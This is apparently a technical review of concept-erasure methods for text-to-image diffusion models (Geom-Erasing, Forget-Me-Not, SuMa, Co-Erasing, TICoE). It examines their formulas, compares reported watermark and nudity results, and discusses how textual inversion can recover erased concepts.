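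The number of marked cells also matters, though its effect is uneven. On the 32 × 32 grid, marking 64 cells gave an ICR of 12.64%, 72 gave 7.36% and 80 gave 7.35%. It's unclear why the first eight extra cells helped so much when the next eight made almost no difference. Chance differences between training runs may be part of the reason.

Liu and colleagues also compared grid sizes. The ICR fell from 18.26% with 8 × 8 cells to 12.64% with 32 × 32, then rose to 16.47% with 64 × 64. They suggest that too many location tokens dilute the rest of the caption. However, the 64 × 64 run marked only 150 of 4,096 cells, or 3.7% of the picture, while the others marked 6.25%. The smaller marked area could explain the worse result just as well.

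Putting only the name in the negative prompt lowered the ICR further, from 7.23% to 7.03%, and improved the FID from 6.42 to 6.15. Adding evenly spaced location tokens lowered the ICR to 5.02% but worsened the FID to 6.99, and random ones gave almost the same result. Liu and colleagues have no explanation for the loss of quality. The tokens come from all over the grid, so they may also push the picture away from whatever else used to appear in those places.

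### The loss weights don't match their description

The last component changes the training loss. Liu and colleagues want the model to learn mainly from the clean parts of each picture, so they multiply the squared error at each position by a weight w:

L = E [w · ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c′)‖²]

With G cells in total, K of them covered, and a constant α (unrelated to the guidance strength), the paper gives these weights:

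covered cells: w = G / (K + α(G − K))

other cells: w = αG / (K + α(G − K))

The denominator keeps the average weight at 1. With the paper's default values of 1,024 cells, 72 of them covered, and α = 0.25, the denominator is 72 + 0.25 × 952 = 310. Covered cells therefore get a weight of 1,024 / 310 = 3.30, and all others get 256 / 310 = 0.83. Each cell covered by the watermark counts four times as much as a cell elsewhere in the picture, although Liu and colleagues write that the watermark should count less.

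The formula is the same in the earlier version and the ECCV version, so this isn't a slip that they later corrected. Changing α within the range they tested, from 0.25 to 0.75, doesn't help either, because any value below 1 favours the covered cells. With α = 4, the formula would match the description, giving 0.26 for covered cells and 1.06 for the others.

*GeoDiffusion* suggests where the formula came from. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to pay more attention to the boxes, because cars and pedestrians are small compared with the background. In the simplest form of their scheme, covered cells get a weight v greater than 1, all others get 1, and a normalisation step brings the average back to 1. A covered cell then ends up with

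vG / (vK + G − K)

Dividing the top and bottom by v gives the formula in Geom-Erasing, with α = 1/v. The default α = 0.25 therefore gives the boxes four times the weight. Liu and colleagues seem to have reused the formula for the opposite purpose without changing the arithmetic.

It is unclear whether their code has the same problem. Under a weighted squared error, the best prediction is a weighted average over the training images that fit the noisy latent. Suppose half of those images have a mark in a certain cell. If marked images had a weight of 0.26 and clean images a weight of 1, the model would behave as if only 21% of the images had a mark there. A weight of 3.30 for marked images would raise that to 77%. Either weight should therefore have changed the watermark rate considerably, but weighting alone moved it only from 30.40% to 29.38%.

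Liu and colleagues also tried an alternative weight that clearly shrinks as the detector's confidence in a mark grows. It produced a better FID, about 6.3, but a worse ICR, between 9.21% and 9.44%, perhaps because a model that mostly ignores the marked areas has less chance to learn what the new words refer to. The default weights didn't have this drawback, which fits the printed formula slightly better than the description.

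The weights have little effect on the main result. With the name and location tokens in place, they changed the ICR by only 0.13 points, so someone who reimplements the method could leave the weights out.

Lowering the weight of marked areas is a sound idea, and ByteDance has used a stricter form of it to train a commercial generator. According to the *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), the previous model's training excluded every picture with a watermark, subtitle, overlaid text or similar defect, about 35% of the collection. For version 3.0, the developers trained a detector on 15,000 hand-labelled images to draw boxes around such defects. If the boxes cover less than 20% of a picture, the picture stays in the training set and the loss ignores the boxed areas. This enlarged the usable dataset by 21.7%. The model needs no word for the watermark because the loss never rewards it for drawing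 one, but the approach only helps developers who can still influence training.

### Results on the original model

In model removal, Geom-Erasing lowered the share of Stable Diffusion's images with a watermark from 11.13% to 7.31% and improved the FID from 9.05 to 8.34. Its watermark rate was lower than the 9.92% of the best text-based method, but still only about a third below the original.

The true effect could be somewhat larger, because the classifier flags some clean pictures. The lowest share of images it flagged in any of the watermark experiments was 4.98%. Even on the generous assumption that false alarms made up 5% of all images, real watermarks would have fallen by only about 60%, from roughly 6.1% of images to 2.3%.

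Data removal probably did better partly because it lets the whole network adapt. With a fixed network, a new token can only produce effects that the existing cross-attention layers allow. If layers that receive no text draw part of the watermark, no token can fully control it.

The results on I2P look much stronger. The share of inappropriate images fell from 39% to 9%, while Safe Latent Diffusion reduced it to 13% and an ordinary negative prompt to 16%. Sexual content fell from 30% to 5%, self-harm from 40% to 6%, violence from 40% to 13% and shocking images from 51% to 15%.

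Location had little to do with this success. NudeNet can locate nudity in an image, but the researchers had no location information for the other six categories, so they added only a token for the concept's presence to those captions. Self-harm fell by 85% without location tokens, about as much as sexual content fell with them (83%). For most of I2P, then, Geom-Erasing amounts to learning a better negative word from images that a classifier has sorted.

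It is also unclear how well the 9% would hold for new prompts. For training, Liu and colleagues generated ten images for each I2P prompt, then reported results on the same benchmark. They mention no separate test prompts, though they used a separate test set for watermarks. The learned tokens may therefore suit the I2P prompts better than others. The two classifiers that sorted the training images are also the ones normally used to score this benchmark.

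Geom-Erasing's scores come from one group's tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and no later study appears to have repeated them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the method as extending erasure to concepts that prompts don't specify, but papers on newer methods rarely compare against it. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) covers the same seven I2P categories and adds several recent erasers to its tables, but not Geom-Erasing.

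### Suppression is not removal

Model removal suppresses the concept during generation but leaves the U-Net's weights unchanged. The U-Net can still draw watermarks, and the rate returns to 11.13% if a user leaves out the negative prompt.

How much this matters depends on who controls the generator. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the learned tokens to every request, and its customers can't remove them. Once the weights are public, anyone can omit the tokens, just as users of the first Stable Diffusion could switch off its safety filter. Omitting them matters a great deal for sexual or violent images but hardly matters for watermarks, which few people want. The learned tokens could even make things worse, because a token that has come to stand for unsafe content may well produce it when someone puts it in the ordinary prompt.

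The learned tokens would probably also do little in fast generators that run without guidance, where ordinary negative prompts don't work.

Data removal changes the weights, but it doesn't remove the concept from the model. In the watermark experiment, the model trained on 80,000 watermarked pictures whose captions described the marks. It should now be better at drawing a watermark when the prompt contains the name and location tokens, but an ordinary prompt no longer produces one. That is enough for a user who wants clean pictures from a model trained on a contaminated dataset, but not for someone who needs the model to be unable to produce the concept.

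The two approaches could be combined, though Liu and colleagues didn't try this. For watermarks, ESD lacks words that affect the picture, and Geom-Erasing supplies them. ESD could take these learned tokens as its concept c and train their effect out of the weights.

In *Detect-and-Guide*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead tried to make suppression more precise. They also taught Stable Diffusion where a concept is and left its weights unchanged, but they didn't put the location into a caption. They started with the words "nude person", whose attention map spread into the background and highlighted a cat. They then adjusted the word embeddings using eight generated pictures, five with nudity and three without, until the map matched a mask of the exposed skin, which was empty for the safe pictures.

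At each generation step, the method computes this map and steers the picture away from nudity only where the map detects it. It steers more strongly where the detection confidence is higher and the detected area is larger. This leaves much more of the picture unchanged than a negative prompt that covers the whole grid.

Li and colleagues tested Detect-and-Guide on 931 sexual prompts from I2P, with four images each. NudeNet's detections fell from 1,070 to 86. ESD-u reduced them slightly further, to 63, but damaged ordinary pictures more. When a vision-language model scored how well images matched 1,000 harmless captions, the original model scored 0.70, Detect-and-Guide 0.72 and ESD-u 0.63. SalUn erased the most of any method compared, leaving no detections, but its score for harmless captions dropped to 0.42.

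Suppression worked less well against deliberate attacks. On one set of adversarial prompts, Detect-and-Guide removed 77.6% of the detections, while ESD-u removed 97.8%. Li and colleagues also found that some prompts trigger memorised pictures, which form within about the first five steps, before the guidance can have much effect. They tested only nudity, so it is unknown whether eight masks would be enough to teach the model about watermarks.

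### No detector, or no location

All of these methods need a detector that can find the concept in an image, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Detectors were fairly easy to obtain for their own examples. LAION had already published a watermark classifier, a text-recognition program could locate lettering, and a public dataset was available for training a QR code detector.

General-purpose models now make this step easier for many concepts. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes how a vision-language model labelled the training data for a newer generator. In a single pass, it wrote a caption and filled in a separate, structured record that notes watermarks, QR codes and blurred-out faces. The caption includes any visible text word for word, which corrects the omission that probably makes lettering an implicit concept. The developers present the record as an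 aid to selecting data, so the generator may still never be trained on a word for watermarks.

A vision-language model can report a watermark because it has learned what watermarks are, but it can't be expected to recognise a private person's face or a texture that nobody has named. The masks in *Detect-and-Guide* also depend on the concept having a name, since the segmentation tool that drew them works from text labels.

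When a concept fills the whole picture, as an artist's style or a colour cast does, its box covers all 1,024 cells. Every affected caption then gets the same complete list of location tokens, which carries no information about position. The loss weights also have no effect, because with K = G the formula gives G / G = 1 for every cell, as does the version that matches the paper's description. The new words can then serve only as a name for the concept. The I2P results show that a name can be enough when the model already represents the concept well, but it wasn't enough for watermarks.

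If a concept has no word and no existing detector, someone would first have to collect example images and train a detector on them. ByteDance needed 15,000 labelled pictures for its general defect detector, though a narrower one might need far fewer. The eraser can also learn directly from the examples, without a detector.

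## Can a few example images supply the missing word?

People can often show a concept that they can't name. A few photographs are enough to specify a face or a toy. An eraser can use textual inversion to learn a word for it from those photographs, then use a second technique to make the model ignore that word.

### How textual inversion learns a word

A text encoder first replaces each token of the prompt with an embedding, a list of numbers (768 in Stable Diffusion 1) from a lookup table. Textual inversion adds a new entry to this table. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) developed it in *An Image is Worth One Word* so that people could put their own cat or favourite toy into generated pictures.

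The user supplies three to five pictures of the thing in different settings. At each step, the method adds noise to pictures from this set and pairs them with neutral captions such as "A photo of S*", where S* is a placeholder. The model guesses the noise as usual, but its weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only the placeholder's embedding v:

v* = arg min over v of E ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c(v))‖²

Here c(v) is the encoded caption with v in the placeholder's position. Gal and colleagues initialize v with the embedding of a rough description, such as "cat", and optimize it for 5,000 steps. After that, S* works like an ordinary word, for example in "an oil painting of S*".

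Inversion finds an input that makes the model draw something like the examples. It doesn't change the weights, so it can't teach the model to draw anything new. That is a drawback for someone who wants an exact copy of their own mug, but it suits erasure, where the model can already draw the unwanted thing.

### Forget-Me-Not, step by step

Zhang and colleagues start with a few reference images, real or generated, and a prompt with tokens that stand for the concept. If the concept has a usable name, those are the tokens of the name. If it is out of vocabulary or hard to describe, textual inversion supplies them. Forget-Me-Not then repeats four steps:

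1. Pick a reference image x₀, a random time step t and random noise ε, and mix them: xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε, where ᾱₜ shrinks as t grows.
2. Run the U-Net on the noisy image with the prompt, and record the attention maps from all the cross-attention layers.
3. Take the maps a that belong to the concept's tokens and add up their squared entries: L = Σ ‖a‖².
4. Adjust the U-Net's weights to make L smaller.

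Zhang and colleagues call this attention re-steering. Suppose the prompt is "a photo of Elon Musk", and a position on the face gives the name a weight of 0.6 while one in the background gives it 0.1. Squared, these weights add 0.36 and 0.01 to the loss, so training acts mostly on the face. The weights at each position must add to one, so any weight the name loses goes to the rest of the prompt.

The loss contains nothing else, so it doesn't compare the model's output with the reference images or use a retain set to protect other concepts. The reference images only ensure that the concept is in the picture when the method reads the maps.

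Because the method doesn't protect other concepts, training has to stop early. The algorithm's stopping rule is "until concept forgotten", and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts need their own settings. When they trained the whole U-Net to forget "broccoli", the model collapsed before it forgot the concept. Training only the cross-attention layers was safer.

Forgetting a concept like Elon Musk takes as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds. Inversion takes additional time, and at Gal and colleagues' setting of 5,000 steps it would take much longer than the forgetting.

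For some concepts that a prompt can describe well, inverted tokens preserved more of the original poses and details than the name did. But for "airplane", forgetting worked with the word and failed with the inverted tokens. Zhang and colleagues suspect that shrinking those tokens' attention maps quickly damages the model's ability to generate pictures at all.

### What the Memorization Score measures

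To test their method, Zhang and colleagues assembled ConceptBench, a set of identities (people, franchises, animal breeds and brands), objects and styles. They also proposed a Memorization Score, or M-Score. To compute it for Elon Musk, they run textual inversion on the same photographs twice, with the original model and with the edited one. They then compare each learned token with the name "Elon Musk", using the cosine similarity of the text encoder's outputs, and count a drop in similarity as forgetting.

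| Concept | M-Score before | M-Score after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 0.916 | 0.684 | 0.232 |
| Apple | 0.696 | 0.493 | 0.203 |
| Google | 0.940 | 0.811 | 0.129 |
| Mickey Mouse | 0.948 | 0.836 | 0.112 |
| Elon Musk | 0.943 | 0.848 | 0.095 |
| Zebra | 0.972 | 0.899 | 0.073 |
| Horse | 0.877 | 0.808 | 0.069 |

Every score fell, but it's hard to say how much the model forgot. For Musk, the angle between the name and the learned token grew from about 19 to 32 degrees, and Zhang and colleagues set no threshold for success. The score also doesn't measure what the model draws when given the learned token. If it still draws a good likeness of Musk, it has kept the face and lost only part of the connection between the face and the name.

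The M-Score can't be used for a concept without a name, because the name is its reference point. All the concepts in the table have names, so the results don't cover the out-of-vocabulary concepts for which Zhang and colleagues added inversion.

In a more recent test, Zhao, Zhang and Yin (*CoreUnlearn*, 2026) erased common objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time, and checked the resulting images with a classifier. The classifier recognised the target in 90.5% of images before erasure, 30.2% after Forget-Me-Not and 9.2% after ESD. It recognised the other objects in 84.5% of images after Forget-Me-Not and 81.4% after ESD. Forget-Me-Not therefore preserved the other objects slightly better but erased the target much less thoroughly. The test restricted every method to the attention layers, which may have suited some better than others.

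### Four images and eight seconds

Fuchi and Takagi (2024), in *Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning*, leave the U-Net alone and edit the text encoder. Their method is close to textual inversion run backwards. It uses four images of the concept, the same kind of caption and the same loss, but training makes the loss larger. In simplified form, each update is

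θ ← θ + λ · ∇ ‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, c_θ(y))‖²

where θ stands for the text encoder's weights, λ for the step size and y for a caption such as "a photo of a banana". The U-Net gets steadily worse at removing noise from pictures of bananas when the caption mentions them.

A squared error has no upper limit, so this training would eventually ruin the encoder. Fuchi and Takagi stop after four passes through the images for proper nouns and five for common nouns. With two images per update, this takes eight or ten updates and seven to eight seconds, compared with the hour they report for ESD-x.

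They update the encoder's feed-forward layers and its last self-attention layer. Changing only the first self-attention layer did not erase Snoopy.

To test whether the example images matter, Fuchi and Takagi replaced them with random noise, and the Eiffel Tower stayed clearly recognisable. With two images the tower still appeared, though some outputs were ambiguous. Too little training probably doesn't explain this, because the four-image version had mostly removed the tower after four updates, about as many as the two-image version received in total. They conclude that the method needs varied images. Four generated images also worked less cleanly than four real ones, and some of the outputs were hard to identify as anything. All this evidence comes from sample outputs for a single landmark.

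The erased concept usually turns into something related, although nobody specifies a replacement. Snoopy becomes a dog, Grumpy Cat an ordinary cat and the Eiffel Tower some other tower. Fuchi and Takagi attribute this to the small size of the edit, which moves the name to a neighbouring meaning. They prefer this to an unrelated picture because the ideal they compare against is a model retrained without the concept. The method failed on "church" and "parachute". They suggest that "church" has too wide a range of meanings for a small edit to move the word outside it.

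This method needs the concept's name as well as example images, because every caption template has a slot for the name. The images show what Snoopy looks like, and the name determines which input the training damages. If the slot were empty, the captions would read "a photo of a", and training would damage the model's response to a phrase that fits almost any picture. A token from textual inversion could fill the slot, but Fuchi and Takagi didn't test that.

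### Prompts that never contain the token

Both methods break the link between a text token and what the model draws. Forget-Me-Not does this where the token enters the U-Net, and Fuchi and Takagi do it in the text encoder. Neither method trains on prompts without the token, so any effect on those prompts is a side effect.

Learning a token from example images doesn't solve the problem of erasing a concept that prompts don't mention. Suppose textual inversion learns a token, S*, from five watermarked pictures, and Forget-Me-Not then stops the U-Net from attending to it. A user's prompt, such as "white sofa", doesn't include S*, so it has no attention map for S* that the edit could have shrunk.

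The approach should therefore do very little about unprompted watermarks. Liu and colleagues' test supports this prediction. Forget-Me-Not barely changed the watermark rate, while FID worsened from 9.05 to 10.05. It is unclear whether their run used the word "watermark" or an inverted token, but their test prompts contained neither. Forget-Me-Not sometimes needs tuning for each concept, so it might have done better with other settings. A longer run could also have lowered the rate simply by damaging the whole model.

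A learned token can still help if the sampler uses it in the negative prompt, where it affects every picture, whatever the user types. Geom-Erasing cut watermarks by about a third this way. Forget-Me-Not instead makes the model ignore the token, which affects only prompts that contain it.

Another weakness is that editing the text encoder leaves the U-Net able to draw the concept, so anyone with the model's weights can bring it back by restoring the original encoder. But Fuchi and Takagi see an advantage in changing only the encoder, because many community models share the same one and could all use a single edited copy.

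### When breaking the link is enough

These methods suit a particular face, character or object that users prompt for with some phrase. Mickey Mouse, for example, rarely appears unless the prompt asks for him or something close to him, so breaking the link between those prompts and his image prevents most of his appearances.

The phrase doesn't have to name the unwanted thing. Zhang and colleagues found that "a photo of a mango" consistently produced dogs, apparently because people give their dogs that name and post pictures of them. The dogs are an implicit concept, but their trigger is known. A negative prompt for dogs wouldn't have been enough, since Mango is also a popular name for cats. After Forget-Me-Not broke the link between the prompt and the pets, the model drew the fruit.

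Their nudity test also depends on a trigger. They generated eight reference images in Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "a photo of naked". In the examples they show, the same prompt produced clothed people or a different scene after erasure. This doesn't show what happens with prompts that lead to nudity without mentioning it.

Some portrait generators take a photograph of the person as input, so removing the person's name does nothing to stop them. Two methods target the face input instead. *PIU* (2026) edits Arc2Face, which generates faces from an identity embedding, a list of numbers that represents a face. *IREU* (2026) changes only the image encoder, so that photographs of the protected person no longer lead to pictures with the same identity.

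### One learned token is not enough

Textual inversion is also a way to attack erasers. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) notes that this technique can often recover an erased concept from a few images. The attack works because a model can have many embeddings for the same concept, and an eraser may remove only some of them.

Nguyen, Tran and Pham (2025), in *SuMa*, examined how many tokens an eraser has to cover. For each of five concepts, they collected a group of tokens from a single inversion run and erased one, and the others stopped working too. But running inversion again on the edited model produced new tokens that brought the concept back. The tokens in the first group had cosine similarities of 0.6 or more with the erased one, compared with only 0.3 to 0.4 for the new tokens.

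They then alternated between erasing and inverting, collecting one token per round. An inversion attack still succeeded 85.32% of the time after they removed two tokens together, but only 3.21% of the time after they removed three. Three tokens seem to span most of the region from which the model generates one of these concepts.

SuMa uses this finding to replace a concept with something similar. In each round it keeps a late token u, which produces the concept, and an early one from step 50 of the inversion, which produces a more general version, such as a cat for Grumpy Cat. It then trains the cross-attention weights W so that the late tokens' outputs fall within the span of the early ones:

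L = Σ ‖Wu − P·Wu‖²

Here u is the encoded prompt with the late token, and P projects onto the early tokens' span. If that span were the horizontal axis and Wu were (0.8, 0.6), the projection would be (0.8, 0) and the loss 0.6² = 0.36. A second term keeps the early tokens' outputs in place.

The next table compares SuMa with STEREO, an earlier method that also collects tokens by repeated inversion but pushes the model away from them without choosing a replacement. The attack percentages measure how often textual inversion with new images brought the concept back in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

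| Concepts | Attack success, no erasure | Attack success, STEREO | Attack success, SuMa | FID, STEREO | FID, SuMa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object subclasses | 84% | 5% | 12% | 27.33 | 18.33 |
| Celebrities | 91% | 2% | 9% | 26.33 | 17.94 |
| Van Gogh's style | 86% | 0% | 5% | 28.04 | 17.18 |
| Characters | 97% | 3% | 17% | 27.04 | 22.34 |

The original model's FID was 17.04, so SuMa preserves image quality much better than STEREO, but its erasure is slightly weaker. The replacement has to be the right distance from the target. Using early tokens from step 70, which already resemble the target, raised the attack success for characters from 17% to 83%. Nguyen and colleagues report that SuMa works less well on sexual content and that the repeated rounds make it slow.

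SuMa learns its tokens from images but still needs the concept's name, because its full loss includes a term that maps that name to a more general one, such as "grumpy cat" to "cat". All its test concepts have names. The learned tokens help block other ways of generating a concept that someone has already named. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test images in which the concept appears without any of those tokens in the prompt.

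*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* describes a newer method that uses no learned token and leaves the weights unchanged. The user provides example images and pairs of keywords, such as "naked body" and "clothed person". The method feeds the images' CLIP embeddings into the cross-attention layers in place of a prompt, and the resulting maps show where similar content is forming. The maps can locate content that the prompt only implies.

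The images only help to choose the area, however. Within it, the method moves the prediction from the unwanted keyword's direction towards the safe one:

new prediction = guided prediction + s × mask × (safe − unwanted)

Here s is the strength, and both directions come from text. The method's start also depends on text, because it begins only when the prompt's effect on the prediction resembles that of the unwanted keywords. A keyword like "watermark" barely affects whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws a watermark, so it would probably work poorly for setting both the start and the direction, even if the example images located the mark perfectly.

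## What do example images add to a text description?

Textual inversion turns example images into a token, which the eraser then handles like any other word. In *One Image is Worth a Thousand Words*, Li and colleagues use images more directly with Co-Erasing, a method that gives the model a picture of the unwanted concept alongside its name during training. The picture and the name can be switched on and off separately, so the experiments give some idea of how well an eraser might work with pictures alone.

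### Ten words for nudity

Li and colleagues tested ESD with increasingly long word lists. They first erased "nudity" by itself, then added "sex", "hentai" and "porn", and continued up to ten words. The next table gives the share of test prompts that still produced nudity. The ordinary prompts come from I2P, and the adversarial prompts were optimised to bring the erased concept back. The adversarial figure also includes prompts that succeeded without optimisation.

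| Words erased | Failures, ordinary prompts | Failures, adversarial prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.42% | 76.05% | 17.29 |
| 4 | 11.02% | 58.47% | 17.22 |
| 7 | 4.23% | 38.13% | 17.52 |
| 10 | 3.39% | 29.66% | 17.83 |

The figures only partly support their conclusion that extra words soon stop helping and make the pictures worse. Ordinary failures leveled off after seven words, but adversarial failures were still falling at ten, so a longer list might have helped further. The FID rose by only about half a point in all. A better argument against word lists is that somebody has to think of the words, and people are unlikely to think of "rhodesian" when listing words for nudity.

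The researchers compared the remaining failures with generated nude pictures. They also had a language model list expressions related to nudity, then looked up which ones best matched those pictures. The top matches included "body as sculpture", "emotive nudity" and "fine art nude", so pictures made from one plain prompt seem to cover meanings that the prompt doesn't express. But every expression on the list was about nudity, so the lookup could not have returned an unrelated word like "birth".

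### A picture as a second prompt

Before training, the original model draws a set of pictures of the concept, 200 in the case of nudity. Each training step picks one at random. CLIP's image encoder and a small projection network turn the picture into four vectors of the same length as the 77 that the text encoder produces. These four vectors enter every cross-attention layer through their own keys K′ and values V′, and the layer adds the two results:

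output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V + softmax(QK′ᵀ/√d) · V′

The first term represents the word, and the second represents the picture. Li and colleagues took the image parts from IP-Adapter, an add-on that lets people prompt Stable Diffusion with pictures.

The training target is the same as ESD's, except that the condition is the word and a picture together. Suppose the unconditional prediction is 0.2, the word alone gives 0.5, and the word with a picture gives 0.6. At η = 1, adding the picture moves the target from −0.1 to 0.2 − (0.6 − 0.2) = −0.2. The picture can also create a difference when the word creates none, which is more useful for unnamed concepts. If "watermark" leaves the prediction at 0.2 but adding a watermarked picture moves it to 0.4, there is a difference of 0.2 to subtract, and the target becomes 0.

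After training, the developer removes the image branch, and the model takes text prompts as before. The method therefore depends on erasure learned from images also working for text prompts. This is plausible because training changes all of the U-Net's weights, and the U-Net processes both image and text conditions. But the U-Net could also reach the training target by learning to counteract the image branch's input, which would leave its response to text mostly unchanged.

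The released code for *Co-Erasing* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model from which ESD or a similar method has already erased a concept using text. It then trains the model for another 1,500 steps with images to extend that erasure.

The image branch can also stay in place during generation. Li and colleagues added example pictures to Safe Latent Diffusion's text description of unwanted content. NudeNet's detections on I2P fell from 125 to 22, while FID rose from 20.17 to 21.15. This version doesn't rely on anything carrying over from pictures to text, but anyone who runs the model can switch it off.

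### Separating the church from the trees

A picture shows more than the concept. When Stable Diffusion draws "a photo of church", it often adds trees, and an eraser that pushes away from the whole picture will push away from trees too. Co-Erasing therefore has a refinement step, in which the word is meant to select the relevant part of the picture. For a picture X and a word Y, the paper gives

c_image = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V, with Q = image encoder(X) and K = V = text encoder(Y)

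Li and colleagues show maps in which the word "church" highlights the cross and the Gothic windows and leaves out the trees.

The printed formula doesn't quite do this. An attention layer always outputs a weighted average of its values, and here the values come from the word. Features from the tree and the cross would both become mixtures of text vectors, so the formula replaces the picture's content instead of filtering it. To select parts of the picture, the word would have to supply the query, and the picture the keys and values. If the word "church" then matched the cross and a window with a score of 2 each and a tree with a score of 0, the softmax would give the cross and the window 47% of the weight each and the tree 6%, which is the effect the maps show. The code may well work this way, or in some third way, since it has a setting for blurring that the formula doesn't account for.

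In either direction, the step needs a word that the encoders connect with the right part of the picture. "Church" is such a word, but an unnamed texture has no word to use as Y.

### Pictures erase more and damage more

Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on nudity.

| What the eraser used | Failures, ordinary prompts | Failures, adversarial prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 20.42% | 76.05% | 17.29 |
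| Word and pictures | 4.30% | 32.60% | 22.98 |
| Refined pictures only | 4.24% | 27.12% | 24.56 |
| Word and refined pictures | 0.85% | 16.96% | 18.77 |

Adding pictures cut adversarial failures by more than half but raised the FID by almost six points. Refinement reversed most of that increase and also improved erasure. Without refinement, pictures did slightly worse than erasing ten words, which gave 3.39% and 29.66% at an FID of 17.83. Li and colleagues don't make this comparison, and they didn't combine ten words with refined pictures.

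The rows in the table probably come from two versions of the test set, so small differences between them deserve some caution. The word-only figures correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 142 (20.42% is 29 prompts), while 0.85% corresponds to one prompt out of 118.

The setting that comes closest to a nameless concept uses pictures alone, without refinement. It failed on 5.08% of ordinary prompts, which is far better than the word alone, but it had the worst FID of all, at 25.82. The same pattern appeared with a painting style and three kinds of object, a tench being a freshwater fish:

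| Concept | Adversarial failures, word only | Adversarial failures, pictures only | Adversarial failures, full method | FID, word only | FID, pictures only | FID, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | 32% | 2% | 2% | 18.71 | 28.75 | 17.40 |
| Parachute | 54% | 28% | 8% | 21.40 | 28.08 | 17.03 |
| Church | 60% | 24% | 6% | 19.42 | 33.62 | 21.15 |
| Tench | 36% | 30% | 4% | 17.36 | 31.28 | 18.34 |

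Example images alone always erased more than the word, but they raised the FID by 7 to 14 points. They did best on Van Gogh, perhaps because a style fills the whole image and leaves little irrelevant content. Even for Van Gogh, refinement with the artist's name lowered the FID from 28.75 to 17.31.

Only the nudity test uses prompts that often don't mention the concept. The other tests use prompts such as "Old stone church in countryside", so they don't show what happens when a church appears without being requested.

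Parts of an erased object occasionally survived, and Li and colleagues suggest that the reference pictures hadn't shown those features. They generated every picture of a concept from a prompt with its name, so the pictures probably miss whatever the model doesn't associate with that name, which is what they were supposed to add. A user who supplied photographs of an unnamed thing would avoid this problem, although real photographs worked less well than generated ones in their nudity test.

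### Later tests are less favourable

Two later papers tested Co-Erasing on nudity and found far more failures than Li and colleagues did. *Bi-Erasing* (Chen, Wang and Li, 2025) reports failure rates of 17.46% on ordinary prompts and 70.65% on adversarial ones, and *Beyond Text Prompts* reports 18% and 56%.

Differences in how the detector was used explain some of this. Li and colleagues counted an image as nude only if NudeNet's confidence was at least 75%, whereas the later papers used thresholds of 50% and 60%. *Beyond Text Prompts* even counted bare feet, armpits and bellies. It is fairer to compare Co-Erasing with ESD within each paper. Adding images removed 96% of ESD's ordinary failures in the original tests, about half in *Beyond Text Prompts* (from 37% to 18%) and only a seventh in *Bi-Erasing*. The last comparison is the least reliable, because the ESD figures in *Bi-Erasing* exactly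 match the earlier published ones and may not come from a new test.

Chen and colleagues also tested their eraser with and without a text description of the unwanted concept. The eraser pushes the model away from pictures of that concept and towards pictures of a safe alternative. For prompts such as "naked person", the original model produced nudity 91% of the time. Erasing with text alone lowered this to 48%, and erasing with both text and pictures lowered it to 32%. Erasing with pictures alone lowered it only to 90%.

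Chen and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' 5.08% failure rate. It would be expected if the U-Net had learned only to counteract the image branch. Chen and colleagues' test prompts also named the concept, which makes them harder than I2P. Another possible explanation is the two-stage code. If Li and colleagues' picture-only runs also started from a model that had already undergone text-based erasure, that earlier step explains part of their low failure rate. It will remain uncertain whether pictures alone are enough for this kind of eraser until someone repeats the experiment from an unmodified model.

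### Erasing the gun and losing the camera

*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) raises a different objection, which is that a model that learns to avoid everything in a picture of a gun may also lose the ability to generate cameras and phones, since they too are dark, compact objects that people hold. The paper's method, TICoE (text-image collaborative erasing), is meant to describe the concept more broadly in words and more carefully in pictures.

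For the words, a language model writes a few dozen descriptions of the concept, such as "gothic church", "ancient stone church" and "church tower". The text encoder turns them into embeddings e₁ to e_N, which form a prompt bank. Each training step then blends them with random weights:

e = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_N e_N, with w drawn from Dirichlet(1/τ, …, 1/τ)

A Dirichlet distribution produces weights that are never negative and add up to one. If three embeddings have the values 1, 2 and 4 in some position and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the blend has the value 1.9. No such weights can take it below 1 or above 4, which keeps the blend among the descriptions and away from unrelated meanings. The method then adds a little noise and rescales the result, which can move it slightly outside that range. A higher value of the setting τ concentrates the weights on fewer descriptions. This relationship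 is reversed in the paper's main text but correct in its appendix.

The pictures enter at a different point than in Co-Erasing. TICoE encodes a reference picture as a latent, adds noise, and makes copies at 100%, 75% and 50% of its size. For a 64 × 64 latent, that gives 4,096 + 2,304 + 1,024 = 7,424 positions. A small transformer, trained together with the U-Net, exchanges information between all of them, so that fine details can be weighed against the overall layout. The method keeps the 4,096 full-size positions, t′, and adds them to the original latent:

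z_fused = z + λ · t′

The U-Net then denoises z_fused with the blended text as its prompt, and the target again follows ESD's formula. The model here denoises the picture, whereas Co-Erasing makes it part of the prompt.

*Beyond Text Prompts* introduces a score called Morpho-Contextual Concept Preservation (MCP) to measure the damage to lookalikes, which are concepts that share a shape or a typical setting with the erased one but mean something else. The paper gives no formula, but the score appears to be the percentage of pictures in which a classifier still recognises the lookalike.

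| Method | Phone, gun erased | Camera, gun erased | Umbrella, gun erased | Dolphin, tench erased | Whale, tench erased | Goldfish, tench erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98% | 93% | 96% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| ESD | 80% | 68% | 93% | 95% | 76% | 76% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 94% | 87% | 94% | 91% | 76% | 60% |
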